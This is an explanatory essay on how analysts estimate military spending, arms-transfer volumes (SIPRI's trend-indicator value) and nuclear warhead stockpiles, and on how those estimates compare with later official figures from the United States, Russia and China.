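To build its estimate, the agency had listed Soviet weapons, worked out what each would cost to make in the United States, and converted the dollars into roubles at a separate rate for each type of product. Analysts had little information on Soviet weapon prices, so they took most of these rates from similar civilian goods, and the last full set of civilian prices dated from 1955. Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977) reports that an analyst from the CIA and another from the Pentagon's intelligence agency went looking for secret Soviet documents and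 found proof that the estimate for 1970 was only about half what it should have been. According to a former head of the Pentagon's agency, officials tried to discredit the evidence until a former defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on a review.

The CIA said its estimate had risen because Soviet arms factories were only half as efficient as it had thought. On this view, the Soviet army was no larger than previously estimated, but its weapons had cost twice as much. Business Week found this inadequate because the estimate for weapons and military construction had nearly quadrupled, from about 5.5 billion roubles to 21 billion, and halving the factories' efficiency could only double it. The magazine could not rule out that the agency had scaled up its figures to fit the secret total.

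Some of the CIA's other figures depended much less on rouble prices. The CIA paper *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the cost of Soviet defence in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than American spending. That figure is what the United States would have paid for the same forces at American prices and wages. The method makes a large conscript army look very expensive, much as a low PPP rate for Chinese soldiers does.

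SIPRI did no better at the time. Beaver reports that SIPRI relied heavily on official Soviet statistics and put Soviet spending at about $63 billion a year in the early 1970s, with a slight fall afterwards. The CIA's dollar figures were $129 billion to $136 billion for 1970–73 and rose through the decade. In 1979 SIPRI substantially raised its earlier figures without giving a reason, according to Beaver. Because it relied on official data, SIPRI had reported flat or falling budgets during a military build-up.

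SIPRI's method for China is more careful, because SIPRI looks for spending outside the defence budget. But many of its additions come from Chinese government accounts, and no secret accounts have leaked that would let outsiders publicly check the total.

### What China declares

In March 2024, China's defence ministry described its spending as "open, transparent, reasonable and appropriate", without addressing any of the items that SIPRI adds. China's reports to the United Nations are more informative.

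The UN Report on Military Expenditures is a voluntary data exchange like the UN Register of Conventional Arms, but it covers spending. China joined in 2007 and says it reports every year, but CSIS could find Chinese reports only for 2006 to 2008, 2017, 2020 to 2022 and 2024. China uses its own short form instead of the UN's template. Its report for 2020 divides 1,292 billion yuan among personnel (30 percent), training and maintenance (33 percent) and equipment (37 percent), and each of these among active forces, reserves and militia.

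According to a note in the report, equipment spending includes "research and experiment", so China's position is that its defence budget already covers military research. SIPRI accepts that the budget covers some of this research but believes that other agencies fund additional work. The report for 2020 gives no separate figure for research, so outsiders cannot compare the two claims.

Foreign analysts still depend on these reports, including those who think that China hides a great deal. Yerger and colleagues and Fravel and colleagues both used the 2020 spending shares to apply separate exchange rates to different parts of the budget. China has since reported that equipment made up 42.4 percent of its spending in 2024. Because Fravel and colleagues give equipment the least favourable PPP rate, the new share would lower their 2024 estimate by about $12 billion, if the rest of the budget still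 divides as it did in 2020.

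## SIPRI's common unit for unlike weapons

Arms transfers are harder to total than military spending, which is already measured in money, because they consist of unlike items such as frigates, missiles and radars. The UN Register of Conventional Arms avoids the problem by counting each category separately. SIPRI wanted a single total for each seller and buyer, so it devised its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which it applies to deliveries since 1950 in its Arms Transfers Database. Perlo Freeman (2018), in *How Big Is the International Arms Trade?*, describes the database as the most widely cited source on the subject and the one most people accept as authoritative.

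### Why sale prices do not work

SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* (2008) gives three reasons for not using price as the common unit. Many prices are secret. Those that become public nearly always cover a whole contract, which may include spare parts, ammunition, training and software changes. Outsiders often can't find out about loans and discounts, so they don't know what the buyer actually paid.

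*Measuring International Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel, 2012) uses two German deals to show how misleading a price can be. The United States paid $3 billion for 345 light helicopters of German design, or $8.7 million each, but $2 billion of this was for 20 years of support. Without the support, the price falls to $2.9 million each. Chile bought 146 used infantry fighting vehicles from Germany for €7.3 million, or €50,000 each, about the price of a large car.

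Gifts are the extreme case, because their price is zero and a table of payments would leave them out. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukraine was the world's largest arms importer in 2021–25, and that 24 percent of all German arms exports in those years went there as aid. Many contracts also involve offsets, in which the seller promises to invest or buy goods in the customer's country, so part of what the customer pays for is not weapons.

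### How SIPRI calculates the value

SIPRI begins with a core set of weapons whose unit production costs are known, and expresses those costs in 1990 prices. Most of the weapons are American, because the United States publishes such costs. Ships and aircraft can share a scale only because SIPRI assumes that cost roughly reflects a weapon's worth as a military resource. On this assumption, a $10 million combat aircraft is worth two $5 million ones, and a $100 million submarine is worth ten of the $10 million aircraft.

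When a weapon's cost is unknown, SIPRI matches it with the core weapon from the same period that best fits its description. It compares the two weapons' weight, speed, range and payload, then features such as electronics, engines, armament and materials. This gives a unit value for a new example of the weapon.

A used weapon gets 40 percent of that value, or 66 percent if the supplier significantly refurbished or modified it before delivery. The total for any set of deliveries is then

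TIV = Σ *nᵢ* × *uᵢ* × *cᵢ*

where *nᵢ* is the number of weapons of type *i* delivered, *uᵢ* is the unit value when new, and *cᵢ* is the condition factor: 1, 0.66 or 0.40. The first four examples in the table are SIPRI's own, for deliveries in 2025. The fifth, from Holtom and colleagues, dates from 2011.

| Delivery | Number | Unit value when new (million TIV) | Condition factor | Total (million TIV) |
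|---|---|---|---|---|
| New F-15 fighters, United States to Qatar | 6 | 75 | 1 | 450 |
| Used Rafale fighters, France to Croatia | 4 | 55 | 0.40 | 88 |
| Aircraft engines, United Kingdom to the United Arab Emirates | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| K-9 guns, built in Australia under a South Korean licence | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Refurbished Leopard 2 tanks, Germany to Singapore | 59 | 4 | 0.66 | 155.76 |

Qatar received only two more fighters than Croatia, but its delivery counts for five times as much. More than half of that difference arises because Croatia's fighters were used, and SIPRI multiplies the value of used aircraft by 0.40 whatever their condition. SIPRI concedes that the real worth of used weapons can vary hugely.

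The British engines were for tanker aircraft that France supplied. When an engine or radar comes from a different country than the aircraft or ship that carries it, SIPRI credits the part to the country that made it and subtracts its value from that of the aircraft or ship, so the total includes it only once.

SIPRI counts the Australian guns as a transfer from South Korea, even though they never crossed a border, because the design and technology came from there. States leave this kind of deal out of the UN Register. Until 2006, SIPRI counted only the average share of a licensed weapon that consisted of imported components. It dropped this discount because the shares were hard to estimate and the margins of error were large, according to the 2007 edition of *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*.

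The licence rule can produce strange results. Ukraine banned military exports to Russia in June 2014, yet SIPRI later listed Russia as the second-largest recipient of Ukrainian arms in 2016–20. The arms were 15 An-148 transport aircraft that a Russian company had built in Russia under a 2005 licence from the Ukrainian company Antonov. After readers questioned the entry, SIPRI explained that it could not tell whether the ban covered existing agreements, or whether the Russian company had broken the licence by finishing the aircraft without Ukrainian parts. A Ukrainian media report, quoting Antonov's parent company, indicated that production had continued under the licence. SIPRI kept the aircraft in the database, noted the doubt in the entry and promised to remove them if it found compelling evidence that the licence had ended.

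### Where the data come from

The open sources SIPRI uses most for arms transfers are specialist military periodicals, newspapers, government publications and the UN Register. Perlo Freeman notes that researchers also look at photographs of military parades on enthusiasts' blogs, because these can confirm that a weapon has arrived.

The sources often differ on dates, numbers or even the type of weapon. SIPRI then makes a cautious estimate, which may be too low, and puts uncertain figures in brackets. Large items such as ships are fairly easy to track, but Perlo Freeman says researchers often have to guess how fast a seller is delivering orders of missiles and light armoured vehicles, which countries buy in large numbers.

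This method does not depend on sellers declaring their exports. China publishes no figure for the value of its arms exports, but George and colleagues ranked it fifth in the world for 2021–25, with 5.6 percent of all exports, and found that 61 percent of its deliveries went to Pakistan. Secrecy can still make reliable estimates difficult, as it did in 2025, when they found that the United States had become notably more secretive about its arms for Ukraine. They also suspect that their figure for Algeria is too low, because there are several unverified reports of deals with Russia.

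### Consistency before accuracy

As with military spending, SIPRI's main priority is to keep the measure consistent over time. Whenever it changes the method, it recalculates the whole series. In 2006 it began to count gun turrets that came from a different supplier than the vehicle or ship, and it added them for every year back to 1950. Otherwise the arms trade would have appeared to jump in 2006. Recalculating makes previously published figures out of date, and SIPRI warns readers not to combine numbers from different yearbooks.

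A consistent error in valuing weapons has little effect on a trend. George and colleagues found that Russia's exports fell by 64 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25. If SIPRI valued every Russian weapon 20 percent too high, the totals for both periods would be too high by the same proportion, and the fall would still be 64 percent. But the error could affect Russia's rank. Correcting it would cut Russia's share of world exports in 2021–25 from 6.8 percent to about 5.7 percent, roughly level with Germany, which SIPRI ranks one place lower. The TIV is therefore better for tracking one exporter over time than for comparing two, although SIPRI recommends it for both.

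Arms exports vary too much from year to year for single-year figures to show a trend. Germany's exports fell from 2.5 billion TIV in 2010 to 1.2 billion in 2011, and its share of the world total fell from 10 percent to 4 percent. Three patrol ships for Brunei made up 16 percent of the 2011 figure. SIPRI counts weapons on delivery, so the figure would have been that much lower if the ships had arrived in early 2012.

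SIPRI therefore publishes its main results for five-year periods. Five-year figures fluctuate less than annual ones but are slower to show a change. Ukraine received far fewer arms in 2025 than in 2023 or 2024, mainly because the United States reduced its aid, but Ukraine is still the largest importer for 2021–25.

### What a TIV figure may be used for

SIPRI recommends the TIV for trends over time and for percentages, such as one country's share of world exports or one supplier's share of a country's imports. It warns against comparing TIV with GDP, military spending, sales values or the value of export licences. A country that imports 500 million TIV of weapons may not have paid $500 million, so dividing that figure by its defence budget would be meaningless.

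SIPRI itself has used the unit close to this limit. It once relied on changes in China's arms imports, measured in TIV, to update a monetary figure in its estimate of Chinese military spending. The update used the trend in TIV, not the level, but it still assumed that China's payments would rise and fall with the TIV of the arms it received.

People often mistake TIV for dollars, partly because the numbers can be similar. For Germany in 2011, SIPRI's figure was 1.2 billion TIV, while the German government reported deliveries worth $1.65 billion and the Congressional Research Service estimated $1.6 billion. Holtom and colleagues call the similarity pure coincidence, since the three figures covered different sets of weapons. The global figures are far apart. SIPRI's total for 2017 was 31.1 billion TIV, while Perlo Freeman estimated that arms deliveries in 2012–16 were worth $88 billion to $105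 billion a year.

### Weapons that hardly register

SIPRI covers more than the UN Register's seven categories, including transport aircraft, large radars and military engines. It leaves out many things that armies need, because public information is too poor to track them:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Artillery of at least 100 mm | Smaller artillery |
| Guided shells, and guided bombs of at least 50 kg | Ordinary shells, unguided bombs and rockets |
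| Portable guided missiles | Rifles, machine guns and other small arms |
| Armoured vehicles | Trucks |
| Drones of at least 150 kg, and one-way attack drones | Lighter drones |
| Engines, radars, turrets and some other large components | Most other components |
| Licences to build a weapon | Repairs, support services and other technology transfers |

A country that gave Ukraine one new K-9 gun would add 4.5 million TIV to its exports, but giving 100,000 ordinary shells for the gun would add nothing. Omitting small arms matters most in civil wars. For the Rapid Support Forces, who have been fighting Sudan's army since 2023, SIPRI could identify four artillery pieces and at least one air defence system between 2021 and 2025. SIPRI's data leave out the rifles, trucks and ammunition that such a force also depends on.

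Cheap drones are a newer problem. The small quadcopters that soldiers use to find targets and drop grenades weigh far less than 150 kilograms, so SIPRI does not count them. It does count one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets, because it classes them as missiles. But SIPRI's unit starts from production cost, so it presumably gives a low value to any weapon whose main advantage is its low price. Iran sent Russia one-way attack drones and other missiles during the war in Ukraine, yet by SIPRI's figures it accounted for only 0.3 percent of world arms exports in 2021–25, the same as Switzerland.

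SIPRI's measure captures only some upgrades. SIPRI considers electronics when it values a weapon, so a new version of an old fighter can have a higher unit value than the original. It also counts a foreign radar or turret that a country fits to a weapon it already owns, but not new software for aircraft delivered years earlier, even if the software lets them fire a better missile.

The TIV also leaves out the arms that countries build for themselves. China's arms imports fell by 72 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, which George and colleagues attribute to growing Chinese production of major arms.

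### The Netherlands and Sweden

Two exporters can rank in opposite order by TIV and by financial value. The table compares George and colleagues' shares for 2016–20 with the official values that Wezeman, Kuimova and Wezeman collected in *The financial value of states' arms exports*.

| 2016–20 | Netherlands | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world arms exports, by TIV | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Official value of arms exports, in 2020 dollars | $3.4 billion | $7.6 billion |

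By TIV, the Netherlands exported 3.5 times as much as Sweden, but by value it exported less than half as much. Sweden could rank higher by value because it sold more ammunition, components and services, or because the Netherlands sold used equipment for much less than 40 percent of its original cost. Part of the gap may also come from national definitions, since each government decides for itself what counts as arms.

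The effect of services is clearer in British figures. British arms export orders peaked at £9.8 billion in 2013, but the same orders were unusually small when measured in TIV. Perlo Freeman attributes this mainly to a large contract to service Saudi Arabia's Typhoon fighters, because SIPRI does not count that work.

Money is the better measure of how much the arms industry earns, but the available figures are poor. The CRS put the world's arms deliveries in 2015 at $46.2 billion, while the US State Department put them at $192 billion. Much of the difference comes from sales that American companies make directly to foreign governments. The CRS leaves these sales out because it considers the data too unreliable, while the State Department assumes that companies deliver everything they hold a licence for. Perlo Freeman rejects both approaches.

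Licences are an especially bad guide to actual exports. The value of French licences has risen to about €150 billion a year, many times what France exports, since it began issuing them at the negotiating stage. SIPRI's *Financial value of the global arms trade* adds up official figures to a world total of at least $138 billion for 2022, but SIPRI stresses that the national figures are not directly comparable. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK defence export statistics 2023* similarly dropped its comparison of Britain with other exporters from the official statistics because of problems with "comparability, coverage and quality".

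### The unpublished judgements

Perlo Freeman's most serious criticism is that outsiders cannot check how SIPRI values a weapon. In 2018 SIPRI published neither a list of unit values nor its criteria for comparing other weapons with core weapons. One staff member made the decisions, and nobody inside or outside SIPRI had peer-reviewed them since the early 2000s. Users could work out most unit values from a spreadsheet version of the database, but SIPRI's website did not link to it. Perlo Freeman, who had worked with SIPRI's internal database, blamed a "historic distrust of the data-using public".

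Some of the values are surprising. SIPRI gave Russia's Su-30MK fighter the same value as the American F-35, although the F-35 is a newer, stealthy design. If that value is too high for the Su-30MK, SIPRI overstated Russia's share of exports in every year when Russia delivered many of these aircraft.

SIPRI has answered some of these points. In 2007 it confirmed that it documents its sources and calculations internally but does not publish them. It now explains the unit with worked examples and lists the characteristics it compares, but not the weight it gives each one. It has been more open about the method's limits, admitting, for example, that a government may overpay for a core weapon to keep a factory open, which would inflate the value of every weapon SIPRI compares with it.

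SIPRI has been less clear about what the TIV measures. In 2002, *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* stated that the TIV "does not measure military value or effectiveness". For example, it said, an F-16 is worth much more to a well-trained air force than to a poorly trained one but has the same TIV in both. In 2012, Holtom and colleagues wrote that the TIV measures transfers of "military capability". SIPRI's current wording, "military resources", fits the method best, because the formula does not include crews, maintenance or tactics. Defence analysts have separate scores for a weapon's value in combat, which a later section covers.

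The secrecy about unit values is less damaging than it would be if SIPRI published only a single national total, because SIPRI also publishes the deals behind its figures. Anyone who thinks the Su-30MK deserves half its present value can look up how many Russia delivered, adjust the value and recalculate the total. A critic can also challenge one delivery, as readers did with the An-148s, and still accept the rest.

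Perlo Freeman concluded that, despite its faults, the TIV was still the best available measure of arms transfers. The British government also came to rely on it as a substitute for monetary value, a use SIPRI advises against. Britain records the value of arms orders but not of deliveries, so it commissioned Lee, Zagdanski and colleagues (2022) to estimate the value of deliveries in *Estimating the level of UK defence exports on a deliveries basis*. They used SIPRI's delivery dates and TIVs to spread the value of official orders over later years, and estimated exports of £8.9 billion for 2017. They listed the use of TIV among the main uncertainties, but still judged this method more credible than the alternative, which used Britain's own customs data.

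## Estimates of nuclear arsenals and how they compared with later official figures

SIPRI also estimates how many nuclear warheads each country has. Warheads are harder to count than frigates or fighters because governments keep many in guarded storage, and only the United States, Britain and France have ever declared the size of their stockpiles. But the United States published its total in 2010, 2021 and 2024, each time after a period of secrecy, so anyone can compare those figures with independent researchers' earlier estimates.

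The best-known estimates come from SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which was founded after the Second World War by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both sets of estimates, and SIPRI's tables are a simplified version of the FAS's, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*. So when SIPRI and the FAS agree on a number, that is no evidence that it is right.

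Both use "stockpile" for the warheads available to a country's armed forces, whether on missiles, at bases or in storage. The "inventory" also includes retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled.

### From launchers to warheads

Researchers can't see the warheads, so they count what carries them. In simplified form, the estimate is

warheads = Σ *Lᵢ* × *fᵢ* × *wᵢ* + *r*

where *Lᵢ* is the number of launchers of type *i*, *fᵢ* is the share of them with a nuclear role, *wᵢ* is the average number of warheads for each, and *r* is the number of other warheads in storage. Commercial satellite images help most with *L*, because they show silos, submarines and missile bases. For the other terms, researchers use budgets, military parades, official statements, leaks and private conversations with officials.

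All of these sources can mislead. SIPRI warned in 2021 that a military agency may exaggerate a rival's arsenal to get more money from lawmakers. Newspapers copy one another's mistakes. Some reported that a new version of China's Type 094 submarine carried 16 JL-3 missiles, when by SIPRI's account it carried 12 of the older JL-2. Researchers can also cite each other in a circle without noticing.

SIPRI uses a country's stock of plutonium or highly enriched uranium only to set an upper limit on its number of warheads. Dividing the stock by the amount one bomb needs is not a reliable way to estimate the actual number, because states keep some material in reserve and their warhead designs differ. Estimates that assume Israel used all its material often put its arsenal at 200 to 400 warheads, while SIPRI's estimate is 90.

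Stocks of enriched uranium are uncertain too. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates that France has about 25 tonnes for weapons, but a 2014 analysis suggested only 6 to 10 tonnes. Estimates for North Korea run from 330 to 1,860 kilograms.

### China's 620 warheads

In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. Their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), gives most of the assumptions:

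| Weapon | Launchers | Assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missile | 300 | A third have a nuclear role, with one warhead each | 100 |
| DF-5A and DF-5C long-range missiles | 11 | One each | 11 |
| DF-5B long-range missile | 12 | Five each, the maximum | 60 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile missiles | 104 | One each | 104 |
| DF-31B missile in new silos | 320 | China has made about half the warheads it will need | 150 |
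| DF-41 mobile missile | 28 | Three each, the maximum | 84 |
| JL-3 submarine missile | 72 | Six submarines with 12 missiles, one warhead each | 72 |
| H-6N bomber | 20 | One each | 20 |
| Weapons not yet in service | | China has already made some warheads for them | 19 |
| Total | | | 620 |

China has published none of these numbers. The Pentagon's count of 300 DF-26 launchers may include launchers for bases still under construction. The figure of 28 DF-41 launchers comes from the number of garages at their bases, according to *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (2026).

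Modest changes to the assumptions substantially change the estimate of China's warheads. The estimate would rise by 50 if half the DF-26 launchers had a nuclear role, and fall by 56 if each DF-41 carried a single warhead to increase its range. Assumptions about the silos matter most. Counting a warhead for every silo would add 170, while leaving the silos out would remove 150.

The number of warheads assigned to China's new silos relies on the American government more than any other figure in the table. Without the silo warheads and the 19 for future weapons, the total falls from 620 to 451. The Pentagon puts the stockpile in the "low 600s", and Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reproduce this from the forces they observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the silos. The Pentagon also reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into these silos,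 but there is no public evidence that any of them carries a nuclear warhead. The estimate of 620 therefore doesn't independently confirm the Pentagon's figure. A reader who distrusts the Pentagon's account of the silos can subtract those warheads and still use the rest of the estimate.

The total is at least physically possible. The fissile materials panel estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues consider enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. That would allow an average of 2.9 kilograms of plutonium per warhead. A much larger arsenal would need more material. By some estimates, two reactors that China is building could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, but China says they are for civilian use. China has not reported its separated plutonium to the International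 Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and others have considerably understated Chinese warhead technology. It cites a 2026 book by Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born researcher at Harvard who says he had unique access to Chinese testing data. Lighter warheads would let China fit more on each missile. The FAS already takes its figures for explosive yield from Zhang's work, but it still assigns one warhead to most types of missile. A missile's ability to carry more warheads doesn't prove that China has made them.

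### When the United States published its total

In 1984, when almost everything about the American arsenal was secret, Tom Cochran and Bill Arkin published an estimate of its size. Alarmed officials called them in to ask where they had got the numbers, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts*.

In May 2010 the Pentagon released the official total in a fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The government then published figures for several years, stopped under President Trump, and released them again in 2021 and 2024. The FAS came close each time:

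| Year of release | Date the figure refers to | Official stockpile | FAS estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | September 2009 | 5,113 | 5,200 (implied) | 1.7% too high |
| 2021 | September 2020 | 3,750 | 3,800 | 1.3% too high |
| 2024 | September 2023 | 3,748 | 3,708 | 1.1% too low |

In *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, Kristensen wrote that the official figure of 5,113 warheads differed by 87 from the FAS's February 2009 estimate, but he did not repeat the estimate. It must have been 5,200 or 5,026, and 5,200 is far more likely because it is a round number. In 2024 the FAS gave the error as only 13, perhaps because it was using a later estimate. Some of the 87-warhead difference could be warheads that the United States retired between February and September 2009, when the stockpile was shrinking.

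The researchers did not adjust their estimates after the official release. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Presses for Release of Nuclear Stockpile Data* had already given the figure of 3,800 in March 2021, seven months earlier.

The official figures released in 2021 and 2024 were fairly easy to estimate. The last official figure before 2021 was 3,822, for September 2017. Repeating it would have given an error of 72 warheads, not much worse than the FAS's error of 50. In 2024, repeating the figure for September 2020 would have given an error of two warheads, compared with the FAS's 40. The 2010 result is much better evidence of skill, since there was no recent official total to copy. Even then, the researchers had official clues, because the government had announced in 2004 that it would cut the stockpile "nearly in half" and in 2007 that it would cut a further 15 percent.

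The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was much less accurate on retired warheads. In 2021 it estimated that 1,750 were waiting for dismantlement, but official data implied about 2,000, according to FAS's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*. FAS had assumed that the United States was still dismantling about 300 a year, but it had dismantled only 184 in 2020. By 2024 the error had grown to more than 660 warheads, which is more than China's entire estimated stockpile. FAS estimated 1,336 retired warheads, but about 2,000 remained because the government had dismantled only 69 in 2023, according to FAS's *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*.

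SIPRI may be repeating this mistake. It estimates that the United States had 1,342 retired warheads in January 2026. To reach that number from about 2,000 in September 2023, the country would have had to dismantle about 280 a year, four times as many as it did in 2023.

The official totals also cannot confirm the individual figures in an estimate. The FAS could have assigned too many warheads to submarines and too few to bombers and still come within 2 percent of the total.

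### Arsenals with no official total

Russia has never declared its stockpile, so outsiders can only compare estimates with one another. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for long-range, or strategic, forces. SIPRI estimates 4,400, including 2,606 for strategic forces. The two estimates nearly match on strategic warheads and differ by about 200 on shorter-range, or non-strategic, ones.

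One would expect estimates and official figures to differ on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Most of the launchers can fire nuclear or conventional weapons, so a new launcher does not necessarily mean a new warhead, and no treaty has made Russia report these warheads. In 2018 the American government claimed that Russia had "up to 2,000" of them, but in 2021 the Pentagon's intelligence agency gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000. SIPRI's figure is 1,794, including 767 for the navy and 232 for the army. Such exact numbers show how the total adds up, but nobody outside Russia knows the size of its arsenal to the nearest ten warheads.

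American officials rely on these estimates anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, written for members of Congress, takes its count of Russia's deployed warheads from the Federation of American Scientists.

Estimates of China's arsenal have changed far more sharply. In about 2006 the Federation of American Scientists announced that China appeared to have some 200 warheads, half as many as previously thought. The earlier estimate had been wrong; China had not destroyed half its arsenal. A rare statement from 2004 supported the lower figure. In it, China's foreign ministry declared that China had the smallest arsenal of the nuclear-weapon states. Britain had declared fewer than 200 operational warheads, so Kristensen inferred that China also had fewer than 200.

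That experience may have made the researchers too cautious about growth. In 2021 SIPRI was sceptical of American forecasts that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, because many earlier forecasts had proved exaggerated. Five years later SIPRI's estimate was about three times the "low-200s" the Pentagon gave for 2020. Korda and other independent researchers had meanwhile used satellite images to find the new silo fields. Chinese officials call the Pentagon's claims exaggerated but have not denied building the silos, and they offer no figure of their own.

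SIPRI's estimate for North Korea has risen too. In 2021 SIPRI thought the country could produce fewer than 50 warheads and had probably assembled even fewer. It now estimates that North Korea has assembled about 60 and has material for at least 30 more. With so little evidence, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the increase is growth in the arsenal and how much is due to earlier underestimation.

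Even a declared plan can be a poor guide to the size of an arsenal. Britain said in 2010 that it would reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but SIPRI now believes the stockpile stayed at about 225 throughout.

### The New START exchange and its end

New START provided part of the missing check on estimates of Russia's strategic weapons. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Every six months, the two governments exchanged a database that listed their missiles, launchers and bombers by type and base and gave the number of deployed warheads.

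The public saw much less. For Russia, it received only three totals, one for each treaty limit, as of 1 March and 1 September. The United States also released a more detailed breakdown of its own forces. The warhead total was lower than the real number because of how the treaty counted bombers. Norris and Kristensen (2010) explain in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010* that the treaty counted the actual warheads on missiles but only one for each bomber, however many it could carry. SIPRI estimates that Russia keeps about 200 warheads at its bomber bases, but its 60 nuclear bombers would add at most 60 to the treaty total.

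The exchange was valuable because satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. American land-based missiles carry 400 warheads, one each, but SIPRI estimates that 800 are available for them. Russia's land-based missiles carry about 892 and could carry 1,092. Either country could therefore deploy hundreds more warheads without building new silos. While the treaty worked, each side had to declare such a change, and the other could send inspectors to check.

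Russia suspended its participation in New START on 21 February 2023, according to the *Blog archive* of the research website Russian strategic nuclear forces. Russia stopped supplying data, and the United States later stopped sending Russia its own notifications. The last Russian totals were for September 2022, more than three years before the treaty expired.

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but apparently did not respond before the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia then said it would observe the limits as long as the United States did.

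Outsiders have no good way to tell whether Russia is keeping to New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. SIPRI assumes that Russia's deployments are still close to the last numbers it reported. Yet SIPRI estimates that in January 2026, when the treaty was still in force, Russia had 1,596 warheads on its missiles, 46 more than the limit, before counting any bombers. Russia may have exceeded the limit, or SIPRI may have assigned a few too many warheads to missiles or submarines that were not fully loaded. If Russia had kept reporting its totals twice a year, they would probably have settled the question.

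Other governments have also become more secretive. Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer publish figures for its operational stockpile or deployed warheads. In March 2026 President Macron said that France would increase its arsenal and stop disclosing its size, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

### SIPRI's figures for January 2026

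SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including 9,745 in military stockpiles:

| Country | Deployed | Total stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 225 | – | 225 |
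| India | 12 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and Korda call all the figures approximate and write that they "contain some uncertainties". They mark a few entries as especially doubtful but give no margin of error for any country. The FAS has the most confidence in its estimates for the United States, Britain, France and Russia, less in its estimate for China, and the least in those for Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is based partly on what American officials have said in private, and SIPRI attaches "considerable uncertainty" to it.

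The lack of error margins matters most when people infer a trend from the totals. SIPRI's estimate of the world's stockpiles rose by 131 warheads in 2025. China accounts for 20 of these, India and North Korea for 10 each, and Russia for the other 91, which SIPRI attributes largely to its own reassessment of how many warheads Russia assigns to shorter-range weapons. Most of the apparent growth could therefore be warheads that Russia already had.

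## The Pentagon's annual report on China's military

The Pentagon sends Congress a unilateral assessment of China's armed forces each year. This assessment is the main public source of the American figures used in independent estimates of China's arsenal.

### The law and its Soviet predecessor

Congress first required the report in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2000. The Department of Defense's *Military Power of the People's Republic of China* quotes section 1202 of the act, which calls for an account of China's "current and future military strategy" and the probable course of its military technology. The act for fiscal 2010 amended this mandate. According to the department's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2013*, the secretary of defense must submit the report to Congress "in both classified and unclassified form", and the unclassified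 version is public.

The Pentagon had published something similar during the Cold War. *Soviet Military Power*, which first appeared in 1981, was a glossy booklet with paintings of Soviet weapons that few Westerners had seen. The Soviet government responded in 1982 with its own booklet on American forces, *Whence the Threat to Peace*.

The best-known exaggeration in *Soviet Military Power* concerned Sary Shagan, a test range in Soviet Kazakhstan. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon suggested that lasers there might already be able to damage satellites. In July 1989 the Soviet government let a group of American scientists and members of Congress visit, and they found lasers far too weak for that. The public learned of the mistake because of that visit, whereas China has not invited Americans to look inside its new missile silos.

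### From classified intelligence to public figures

The Department of Defense published the latest edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, on 23 December 2025. It mostly covers 2024. The Pentagon grades many of its claims with words such as "probably", "likely" and "almost certainly", but includes no list of sources. Readers can therefore tell roughly how confident the analysts are, but not why.

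A typical claim in the report is that China has "likely" loaded more than 100 of its new missile silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not find enough evidence for this in commercial satellite images. He suggested that the claim might be based on spies or intercepted signals, which the Pentagon could hardly publish.

The 2025 edition is also shorter than its predecessors because the Pentagon chose to focus on new information. It leaves out China's ballistic missile submarines entirely, which Korda takes to mean that the Pentagon had nothing new to report about them. A reader who wants the full American view therefore has to consult several years' reports. Some of the material was old, including maps that show missile bases as of April 2024, 20 months before publication.

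### The main figures

| Subject | Pentagon's figure in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | Low 600s at the end of 2024; more than 1,000 by 2030 |
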